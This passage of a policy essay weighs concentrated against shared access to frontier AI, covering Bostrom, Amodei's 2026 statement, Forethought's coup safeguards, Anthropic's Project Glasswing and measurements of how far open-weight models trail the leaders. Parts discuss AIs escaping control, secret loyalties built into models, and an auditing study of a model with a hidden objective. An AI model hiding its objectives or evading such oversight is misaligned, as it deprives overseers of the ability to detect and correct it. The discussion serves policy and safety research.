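He also wants global coordination to protect digital minds, meaning AI systems whose own welfare might matter. Owners of digital workers would have an incentive to keep copying them until one more copy earned barely enough to pay for its electricity and hardware. A country that protected digital minds by law could lose the business to one that did not, since software moves easily across borders.

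It is hard to get from a few leading developers to a broad singleton, an institution that represents everyone. Fewer holders of advanced AI could coordinate more easily, as Bostrom says, but they would also be best placed to seize power for themselves. A singleton that made a serious mistake would have no outside competitor to correct it. Someone who wants a broad singleton therefore has reason to worry about who holds the lead before it forms, and keeping research secret does nothing to make those people accountable.

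The case also depends on how much moral weight future generations get. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today may find a close race attractive. The resources of a future civilisation could be so vast that a small share would benefit a person nearly as much as a large one, so getting some share matters more than getting a large one. Openness makes it more likely that most people get something, and it may bring the benefits sooner, while more of today's population is alive to enjoy them. Someone who gives future generations equal weight would care more about avoiding a disaster that ended humanity's prospects. Bostrom reaches his tentative verdict against closer competition from this second standpoint.

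### Whether many AIs would keep each other in check

Some people hope that many advanced AIs would be safer than one, because no single system could get far enough ahead to do extreme damage, and the others would contain any that escaped control.

Bostrom doubts that other AIs would protect people from a dangerous one, because they might not act in people's interests either. Competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human-like species that lived alongside them. If developers all build on the same published code, their AIs might also share a flaw that disables the same safeguard in the same circumstances, leaving none fit to contain the others. Openness makes this more likely because laboratories can use published designs instead of inventing their own.

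Separate systems can also fail together without sharing a flaw. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes as simple trading programs reacted to one another. Advanced AIs could interact in ways that are much harder to predict, and might coordinate more effectively than people can. Even a stable balance of power could end if one AI or a coalition of AIs made a technological breakthrough.

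Bostrom says the balance might work if different developers gave their AIs different goals, none of the AIs was strong enough to seize control, and they competed for customers and investors by offering good terms, much as companies do. But companies compete peacefully partly because a state enforces the law. For a world where no state is strong enough to enforce the law on AIs, he suggests a less attractive comparison with seventeenth-century Europe, where small principalities sought safety by allying with powerful states.

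These are good reasons not to rely only on having many AIs, but they don't show that fewer AIs would be safer. Two closed developers can also share a flaw, because they use similar methods and hire each other's staff. If there is only one advanced AI and it escapes control, no comparable AI exists to contain it. Bostrom accepts that the overall effect is unclear, and he gives it less weight than the loss of the option to slow down.

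### Amodei's statement of July 2026

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the best-known recent version of the case for leaving the lead with a few developers. He described two fears in the statement that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026 to explain its position on open-weight models. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most capable such threat. This fear applies whether or not the weights are open, since the most dangerous model might be one that developers train in secret for the Chinese army.

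His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open weights may add to these dangers. Amodei still opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be terrorists. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

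He proposes three measures instead:

- Governments should stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. Amodei thinks China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips.
- They should act against industrial-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, though not past it.
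- They should require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and exempt weaker models from start-ups and universities. The tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks it might, because biological weapons threaten China too.

The first two measures would help American developers keep their lead, but only the third requires anyone to be careful. If the first two worked, they would provide some of the slack that Bostrom thinks a careful developer needs, although American companies would still be racing each other.

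Amodei agrees with much of the July open letter that Microsoft and other companies signed, but not with its claim that open models strengthen defence. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, he worries that a capable model could help attackers quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defenders would need years even if all went well. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. He wants tests to settle the question case by case.

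Tests can show whether a model helps a novice make a virus, but not how fast a health service would distribute a vaccine. Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, point out that a biological attack also requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that people don't get from reading instructions. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, whichever model an attacker uses. That would narrow the attacker's advantage, but Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has a poor record of investing in such defences.

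Amodei's critics think his measures would have much of the effect of a ban. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, compares distillation to learning from other people's work and denies that it is theft. He finds the complaint hypocritical because Anthropic built a library of pirated books and later paid authors a large settlement. He also expects distilled models to stay some way behind the frontier, and warns that restrictions would lead the next generation of programmers to build on foreign tools.

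The charge of hypocrisy doesn't rebut Amodei's security argument that distillation lets China make up for a shortage of chips. But chip controls and limits on distillation would weaken many of the best open-weight models, because Chinese companies make them. Anyone who values those models as a check on American companies has reason to see this as a drawback, even without a ban.

### Keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists

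In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose a broader plan for restricting access. They fear that widely available AI with the skills of an expert hacker or virologist would make it much easier for terrorists to cause a catastrophe. They recommend nonproliferation for such capabilities, modeled on controls on nuclear and biological weapons.

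They would restrict a capability if it favours attackers over defenders and could cause catastrophic damage. To do this, they propose that governments track advanced chips, developers guard model weights against theft, and technical safeguards stop models from helping attackers. They draw a red line at releasing the weights of an AI with a virologist's expertise.

However, Hendrycks and colleagues do not want a single developer or country to lead. They reject one project racing to a monopoly and call their plan a "Multipolar Strategy". They expect a state to sabotage a rival's project if it looks likely to give that rival sole control of superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends this view, arguing for example that an American promise to use such a system peacefully would not reassure Russia. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's argument, because a lead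 long enough to allow a safe pause might also be long enough to provoke an attack.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts the danger from terrorists but rejects nonproliferation as the remedy. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she distinguishes the frontier, which gets more expensive to reach, from any fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb required less and less uranium, until the authorities had to watch everyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

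She suggests treating the time before a dangerous capability becomes widely available as an *adaptation buffer*, in which governments and companies prepare for it. They could stockpile protective equipment, for example, or help power companies secure their networks. Limited restrictions can lengthen the buffer, so she supports keeping new frontier models private until open equivalents appear months or years later. She admits that if AI advances very fast, the buffer may be too short to prevent a catastrophe.

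Toner's objection is convincing against a permanent effort to keep a fixed capability from small groups, but it is much weaker against the case for a few frontier leaders. She points out that training the most advanced models requires very large numbers of chips, so export controls can realistically reduce how many developers do it. She also says her argument doesn't cover the risk that AI systems themselves take over, which is Bostrom's main reason for wanting a leader to be able to stop.

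Kapoor and Narayanan object to giving the state more control over research, and their objection applies whether the restrictions are meant to stop terrorists or to keep frontier development to a few developers. They want supporters of restrictions to say how far the state should go, for instance whether officials should approve every new model or limit researchers' movement between countries. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites the American government's criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions on encryption, which became the basis of online banking. This precedent is a good reason to be wary of state power, but encryption mainly protects people, whereas an AI with a virologist's skills might mainly help attackers.

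### Whether the leader stays cautious, and who profits

The case for a long lead depends on whether the developer uses it to work on safety. A developer that is nine months ahead can instead use the time to get twelve months ahead.

Bostrom suggests that an exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded group might do better to keep less conscientious outsiders away from its work. He recognises that this reasoning is easy to abuse, because most groups will think they are exceptional whether or not they are. He also thinks developers deceive themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because feedback on capability is more objective. Outside experts could correct that bias, so a secretive leader loses one of the checks most likely to keep it careful.

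Even a sincere leader may become less cautious. By August 2026 OpenAI's head of safety systems, its head of ethics and other prominent safety staff had left, according to Axios. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that how long the new precautions lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment. Since 2025, OpenAI's rules for managing dangerous capabilities have also allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This supports Bostrom's claim that careless rivals can lead a careful developer to lower its standards, but it also means that nobody can assume the leader will stay cautious.

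The companies that warn against open models also stand to make money if governments listen. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August 2026 and that the company was preparing to go public. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The real AI doomsday scenario?* calls Amodei's conclusions cynical and connects them with the plan to go public. Sacks calls Anthropic's strategy "regulatory capture", meaning that a company promotes rules it can afford to follow but its competitors cannot. He thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to centralize".

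Calls for a slowdown have met the same suspicion. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported critics' fear that a slowdown among the largest companies would consolidate their power just as others were trying to catch up. When Anthropic and OpenAI both called on 30 November for legal limits on the pace of AI development, the investment banker Wang Jiyue told the Chinese newspaper 21世纪经济报道 that they were responding to a real emergency and also pursuing monopoly profits (*AI两巨头同时给大模型踩刹车，为紧急避险也为垄断获利？*, 2026). The two motives are compatible, but the leaders profit mainly when the law slows everyone else too, because followers can catch up if only the leaders slow down.

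In August, after the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, Amodei wrote that the company tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, for example by exempting firms below a certain revenue or models that cost little to train. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much compute, and said open models only partly solve this because they need compute too. Kahn sides with him on regulation, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite strict rules, though he grants that large chains probably find it easier to comply.

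A developer's support for rules that would cost it money is better evidence of caution than its warnings about competitors. In July 2026 Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, require public reports on the findings, and let the state's attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. Axios reported that OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements.

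## The case for sharing access under conditions

The independent tests that Anthropic endorsed in Massachusetts would let outsiders check a leading developer without giving them its models. Many people who fear concentrated power want remedies of this kind. They agree that no company or official should have sole access to the best AI, but they think this can be prevented without giving it to everyone.

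### What Forethought recommends

In its report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought treats exclusive access as a main danger and proposes sharing different capabilities with different people. Several government bodies should oversee military capabilities, and few others should have them. Hacking capabilities should go first to the people who secure critical systems, especially inside AI companies and the armed forces, then to others once those systems are safer. A developer's employees and auditors should have access to its best AI for AI research so they can detect secret loyalties. Strategic advice should usually be available to the public. If that proved too disruptive, Forethought would still give it to auditors, board members, every political party and foreign governments.

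These recommendations balance the risk of a coup against the risk of terrorism. A coup is easiest when only one person or group has a dangerous capability, while terrorism becomes more likely as more people have it. Sharing the capability with a dozen institutions that distrust each other may keep both risks fairly low. Forethought warns that denying access to everybody works only if nobody can get around the ban, because anyone who did would have exclusive access.

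Developers can give others conditional access to a model's capabilities without publishing their research. An opposition party can ask a model to look for loopholes in a government's emergency powers without learning how the developer trained it.

Buying military systems from several suppliers depends on some diffusion of AI capabilities. Forethought wants armies to use autonomous systems from more than one maker, so that no maker could stage a coup by building a secret loyalty into its machines. But if three drone makers all rely on one company's AI to design and pilot their drones, that company could build a secret loyalty into all of them. The army therefore needs several AI developers of comparable skill, which requires followers to keep up with the leader. Some ideas or staff probably have to move between companies, but three or four capable developers might be enough, and they need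 not publish anything.

Developers and governments can divide decision-making power among more people without sharing any research. Forethought suggests strong independent boards, and wants employees to keep their influence even after AI could replace them. Contracts between a developer and a government could let either side veto especially dangerous projects, which Forethought thinks is fairly easy to implement. An army could put different groups of autonomous weapons under different officers, or require several people to approve any order to a large group of them.

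Transparency lets outsiders know what a leading developer has and does. Forethought wants developers to disclose what their models can do, including models they use only internally, and to tell trusted outsiders who uses the models, for what and with how much compute. It also wants developers to configure their systems to alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. A rival could learn from such disclosures that something is possible, which may save it some failed experiments, but it would still have to work out the method.

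Auditors need more than that. Forethought cites a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams examined a model with a hidden objective. The teams that could see its training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. Auditors looking for secret loyalties should therefore see the training data and the model's internals, and ideally the training code. They also need the latest research on detection. Giving auditors all this does spread research, but only to a small number of people.

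Forethought advises against a single national AI project unless one is necessary to reduce other risks. It accepts that such a project could ease racing between companies and better protect model weights. If a government built one anyway, several companies could hold licences to adapt its models and sell access to them, while legislators, courts and ideally allied countries oversaw the project. Forethought cites the Quebec Agreement as a precedent for sharing decisions between countries. The agreement gave the United States, Britain and Canada a joint committee on developing nuclear weapons.

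### Four ways to limit access

The main proposals differ in what they give people, when they give it and whether anyone can take it back.

| Arrangement | Who gets what | When | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured access | Approved users get a service; auditors may also see the model's internals | While the developer runs the service | The developer, or a government that can give it orders |
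| Early access for defenders | Security teams get a model with fewer safeguards | Before other people get the same capabilities | The developer or its government |
| Adaptation buffer | Governments, companies and the public get time to prepare | Until openly available models catch up | Nobody, once those models are out |
| Tiered release | Users get more access if tests show that it is safe, up to the weights | After each round of tests | The developer, until it hands over the weights |

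Developers can combine these arrangements. A security team might use a new model through a controlled service during the months when the developer tests whether it can safely release the weights, and a hospital might use that time to repair its network.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how early access for defenders works in practice. The model was so much more capable than its predecessors that Anthropic decided not to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times.

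Anthropic's staff had the model first, from 24 February. Some outside partners had used it for several weeks by 7 April, when Anthropic announced the programme and named eleven launch partners. Four were large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services), two design chips (Nvidia and Broadcom) and three sell security or networking products (CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco). The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access too.

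The partners could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens, or fragments of text, and $125 per million output tokens. The partners agreed to share what they learned with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

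On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to the company's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), an attack on most partners' code could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

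Fable 5, the public version with stronger safeguards, followed nine weeks after the April announcement. Anthropic still offers separate versions to public and vetted users. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2. Prices for Mythos 5.2 start at about a third of what Anthropic set for Mythos Preview.

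Since 6 October security professionals have been able to apply for access instead of waiting for an invitation. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

- *Defense Access* covers work such as analysing malicious software. Individuals can apply with a passport or similar document, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days.
- *Red Team Access* lets organisations test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. Up to 75 people in each organisation can use it, and the organisation must carry out background checks.
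- *Specialized Access* is for testing critical systems such as power grids and payments between banks. It covers up to 25 people in each organisation, and Anthropic reviews every application with the American government.

Most users must let Anthropic retain their data to check for misuse. They also need separate approval to use the model to serve clients. Anthropic can withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

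The programme gave defenders a head start, but it was not designed to check Anthropic's power. Anthropic chose the partners for the software they maintain. None of the launch partners was a legislature, a court or a public watchdog. At least one, Google, was a frontier rival and could see what Anthropic had built, but only while using it for defence. Someone worried about coups would want auditors and legislators from several parties near the top of the list.

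The controls were also imperfect from the start. A few unauthorised people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026).

### Using the time before a capability spreads

A head start helps only if people use it. Toner, who proposed the adaptation buffer in 2025, counts it from when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability. Suppose developers see one coming six months before any model has it, and openly available models follow a year after the first frontier model. Society then has eighteen months to prepare. Delaying open release by three months would lengthen this to twenty-one months, and so would a warning three months earlier.

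Toner therefore values tests that forecast dangers as well as delays. Some developers run *uplift trials*, which measure how much a model helps people with a task such as making a biological weapon. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices create known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to do this.

She sketches how to use the time, but stresses that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. Governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure and plan how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. Security companies could build new AI capabilities into widely used defensive software before attackers had them. Against biological attacks, governments could watch for outbreaks and pay for treatments that work against many viruses. Several of these measures don't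 involve AI, so the people carrying them out need a warning more than access to a model.

When Toner presses people who call for nonproliferation, she finds that many want something similar. They would delay open release by a year or two and give defenders access first. She thinks they hurt their cause by sounding as if they want permanent surveillance.

The buffer can end without warning. Toner mentions that someone might discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. A developer cannot prevent this by keeping its newest model private.

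Project Glasswing shows how hard it is to use the time well. By Anthropic's count, its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June, but people then had to verify, report and fix each one, and Anthropic now calls this work the bottleneck. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, so its roughly 200 partners were at most one in a thousand of them. It expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards.

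More money for repairs could help more than a longer delay. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and they may not have time to handle a flood of reports. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced a fund with $35 million in credits for organisations that help these maintainers. Credits pay for a model's work, but people still have to check the repairs and persuade users to install them.

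### Release that depends on test results

A developer may want to release a model's weights eventually but not at once. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, propose matching openness to demonstrated safety. Most models would remain fully open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. Others could experiment with it in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that prevents them from copying its weights.

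Özcan and colleagues' example of verified access is the UK Biobank, which gives medical data to approved researchers who meet its security standards. The comparison is useful but a little optimistic, because a leak of some Biobank records leaves the rest private, while one researcher who leaks a model's weights can give everybody the whole model. Legal terms are a weak defence, as Özcan and colleagues argue. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its Llama models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes. A sandbox avoids this problem as long as its operator keeps the weights secure.

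Özcan and colleagues also ask whether some future models will be too dangerous for any open tier. Most of the world would then have no access to those models, and they accept that this might be the safest course. This should trouble anyone who supports tiers mainly as a check on power, because developers would be least likely to share their most powerful models.

Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI), the Chinese developer of the GLM models, have since written a more detailed scheme together. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides models into green, yellow and red zones. Under the framework, developers can release green models in full and should suspend the release of red ones. For yellow models, they can choose a limited form of access, such as a service, downloads for approved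 users or a staged release.

The framework sets stricter limits for open weights than for models offered through a service. One reason is that a skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for people who couldn't have removed them. A developer therefore has to consider what the most capable downloader could do with the weights, even if most downloaders are harmless.

Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. Vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings. Other users then got access through a service, and Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This gave the security partners time to find problems while Z.AI could still change the model or stop the release. Once the weights were public, the partners no longer had privileged access and Z.AI no longer controlled the model.

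### Laws that make leaders disclose and submit to audits

Three American states have passed laws that spread information about the leading developers without spreading their capabilities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

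A rival can't build a model from a safety framework or an incident report, so these laws avoid most of the danger of publishing research. They also create some checks that a developer can't cancel. But a framework reveals little about who inside a company is currently using its best model and for what, and Forethought considers that information important for preventing a coup. Whether the Illinois audits help with that will depend on what auditors are allowed to see.

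### Who decides whom to trust

Under most of these arrangements, somebody has to decide who is trustworthy, and that decision is a form of power. For example, a bank that gets a model months before its competitors can secure its systems first, while a newspaper that investigates the developer may not get the model.

Anthropic chose the participants in Project Glasswing. Its later programme gives applicants some idea of its criteria. In an earlier October version of the terms, Anthropic said it would consider whether an applicant's legal environment might allow someone to compel access or divert the capability, and would be more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are sensible precautions against misuse, but they leave an American company to judge which foreign organisations can defend themselves with its best model.

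The American government has begun to take part in decisions about access. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The law firm Taft explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that officials must design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it, and officials would help to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. Fenwick, another law firm, warns in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the criteria for trusted partners remain undefined, although the choice of partners could affect competition.

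Officials soon showed that a voluntary scheme can involve considerable pressure. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that the government approved the partners who could preview OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that he didn't think the process was optimal, according to Sobhan.

This arrangement would end the developer's exclusive access to its model, but it might create another kind of exclusive access, because the first outsiders to see the model would work for the executive branch. A head of state might also attempt a coup, so Forethought wants legislators from all major parties, as well as officials, to have information and access.

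One reply is that if developers don't share access with an imperfect list of organisations, they may not share it at all. A developer that shares its model with 200 organisations has less exclusive power than one that shares it with nobody, even if it chose all 200. Clear rules could also limit the discretion of both companies and officials. After the June shutdown of its models, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Lawmakers could hold the process for granting and withdrawing access to the same standard, and reserve places for auditors, opposition parties and researchers whom the developer would not have chosen.

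### Access that someone can take away

The June order also cut off Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that about 100 American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure regained access when the government first relaxed the order. The programme then had about 200 members. Members abroad had to wait at least until the government lifted its controls on 30 June, and the Commerce Department said it could reimpose them. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch" and wanted the European Union to secure its own AI.

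The ability to withdraw access is useful against a partner who turns to crime, but much less so when the danger comes from the developer or the government, because they can cut off the people who are supposed to restrain them. A parliament that used a leading developer's model to look for secret loyalties could lose access when it most needed the model.

Forethought acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that one person cannot remove some of them alone, such as government oversight and contract terms enforced by technical controls. Safeguards that impose little burden and have wide support are also harder to abandon. A sudden loss of access might even serve as a warning, since auditors who had been checking a system every week would notice it.

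But a warning does little for people who have lost their only capable AI. They would need another supplier, preferably one that the same person or government couldn't control. Conditional access therefore works better alongside competition between developers than in place of it, which is why Forethought recommends several suppliers as well as shared access. An older open-weight model could also serve as a backup if it were good enough for the work.

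### Developers outside the rules

Conditions in one country do not bind developers in another. Özcan and colleagues show how this can undermine one company's caution. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4 might increase the risk from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure the danger that worried Anthropic, so they don't prove that R1 was equally dangerous. But anyone could download R1, whatever Anthropic decided about Opus 4.

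This is a serious problem for permanent restrictions. It matters less for an adaptation buffer, because Toner assumes that other developers will catch up and asks only that people prepare before they do. Anthropic planned Project Glasswing on the same assumption.

Foreign developers may also adopt conditions. Z.AI, whose GLM-5.2 had benefited from the American shutdown in June, said it released GLM-5.3 in stages because it was worried about misuse. This is one example, and there is no evidence that competitors will do the same if they lose customers by waiting. Özcan and colleagues want the government institutes that test AI to agree on common standards across countries, so that a model too dangerous to release openly in one country can't be freely downloaded from another.

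## How far behind the leaders the followers are

When Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing in June 2026, it expected many other companies to have models like Claude Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. The first such models came sooner. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), written by Anthropic researchers, reported that similarly capable models had arrived about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

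Most estimates put the best open-weight models three to ten months behind the best closed ones, depending largely on the tests. How much of the catching up comes from published research is much less certain. GLM-5.3 is only one case, so it doesn't show how far followers usually trail, and it doesn't show whether published research helped Z.ai build it.

### How to turn test scores into months

Two models are directly comparable only if both have taken the same test, and a test stops being useful once every new model scores near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gets around this by using results from many overlapping tests to place models on a single scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes such a scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 on the index at its release in March 2023, and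 GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025.

The idea resembles exam marking. If students sit different papers that share some questions, an examiner can estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses this approach for its own comparisons and gives the formula. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

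*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI finds the capabilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) that best fit all the results, then converts them to a scale on which every 400 extra points of capability multiply a model's odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 800. If V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

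Analysts express a gap in months by finding when the leaders had the follower's current score. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index when it came out on 20 April 2026. That is above GPT-5's 150 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025. So Kimi K2.6 roughly matched the frontier as it stood just before Gemini 3 Pro, and trailed by five months.

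Epoch AI made this comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, using the best open-weight model available each day, and found an average lag of four months. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. This is a lenient test, and if Epoch had required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag would have been six months.

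Epoch AI also measured the gap in points and found an average of 8. It reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, the date of the first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem before answering. At that rate, the leaders take about seven months to gain 8 points, which is closer to the stricter estimate of six months than to the headline figure of four.

### What the measurements found

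Other groups have used different tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for hacking and for visual reasoning, which Epoch tested with photographs of furniture assembly.

| Period or date | Comparison | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Open and closed models, general index | 3.5 | Epoch AI |
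| January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, general index | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, nine tests | 8 | CAISI |
| 2026 | Open and closed models, nine public tests | 4–6 | Separate analysis of 17 tests |
| 2026 | Open and closed models, eight private tests | 8–10 | Same analysis |
| July 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 4–7 | AISI |
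| September 2026 | Open and closed models, furniture assembly | 7 | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking | 6–7 | Epoch AI |

These figures don't show that the general gap widened between 2025 and 2026. The 90% confidence interval for the first estimate runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes the second estimate, and Epoch AI calculated the two averages in slightly different ways. The gap also varies widely. Epoch estimates that open models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model from mid-2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

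Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, explain this variation as a cycle in which a leading laboratory makes an advance, then others work out what it did and close the gap. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and find that open models matched each era's first closed model in half the time it took in the previous era. Three eras are not much evidence for a trend, and the analysts chose each era's tests partly by personal taste.

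Their finding can also be reconciled with the separate analysis of 17 tests, which found that the gap had grown since January 2025. Followers may match the first model of an era sooner while the leaders move further ahead with their later ones. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model on Epoch's index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and a typical model has stayed on top for about seven weeks. A follower that is four months behind has therefore missed two or three changes of leader.

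The frontier has also been moving faster recently. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. That is a gain of 15 points in under seven months, about twice the earlier rate. If the leaders keep up this pace, a six-month lag will mean a larger gap in capability than it did in 2025.

### Why private tests show a larger gap

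The choice of tests affects the results more than the choice of formula. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, whereas CAISI found it comparable to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and two of them used questions that are not public. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on several public tests, and both scored 96% on one set of competition mathematics problems. But V4 Pro scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of translating programs into another programming language, and 46% to 79% on abstract puzzles that few outsiders have seen.

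The analysis of 17 tests found the same pattern across many models. Open models lagged behind closed ones for almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones. For each test, the analysts noted when a closed model first passed each of a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and how many months later an open model did.

The most likely explanation is that developers of open models prepare their models more heavily for public tests. They may choose training methods because they raise a well-known score, or accidentally leave some test questions in the training data. Closed developers can do this too, but they have more paying customers to learn from and may rely less on published scores to attract attention.

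Other causes probably account for part of the difference. People who run private tests often use outside companies to host open models, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. All three reasoning tests in the analysis were private, so the private results may partly reflect what the tests cover. Some public tests are also too easy to separate the best models, since a model that scores 96% can be beaten by at most four points.

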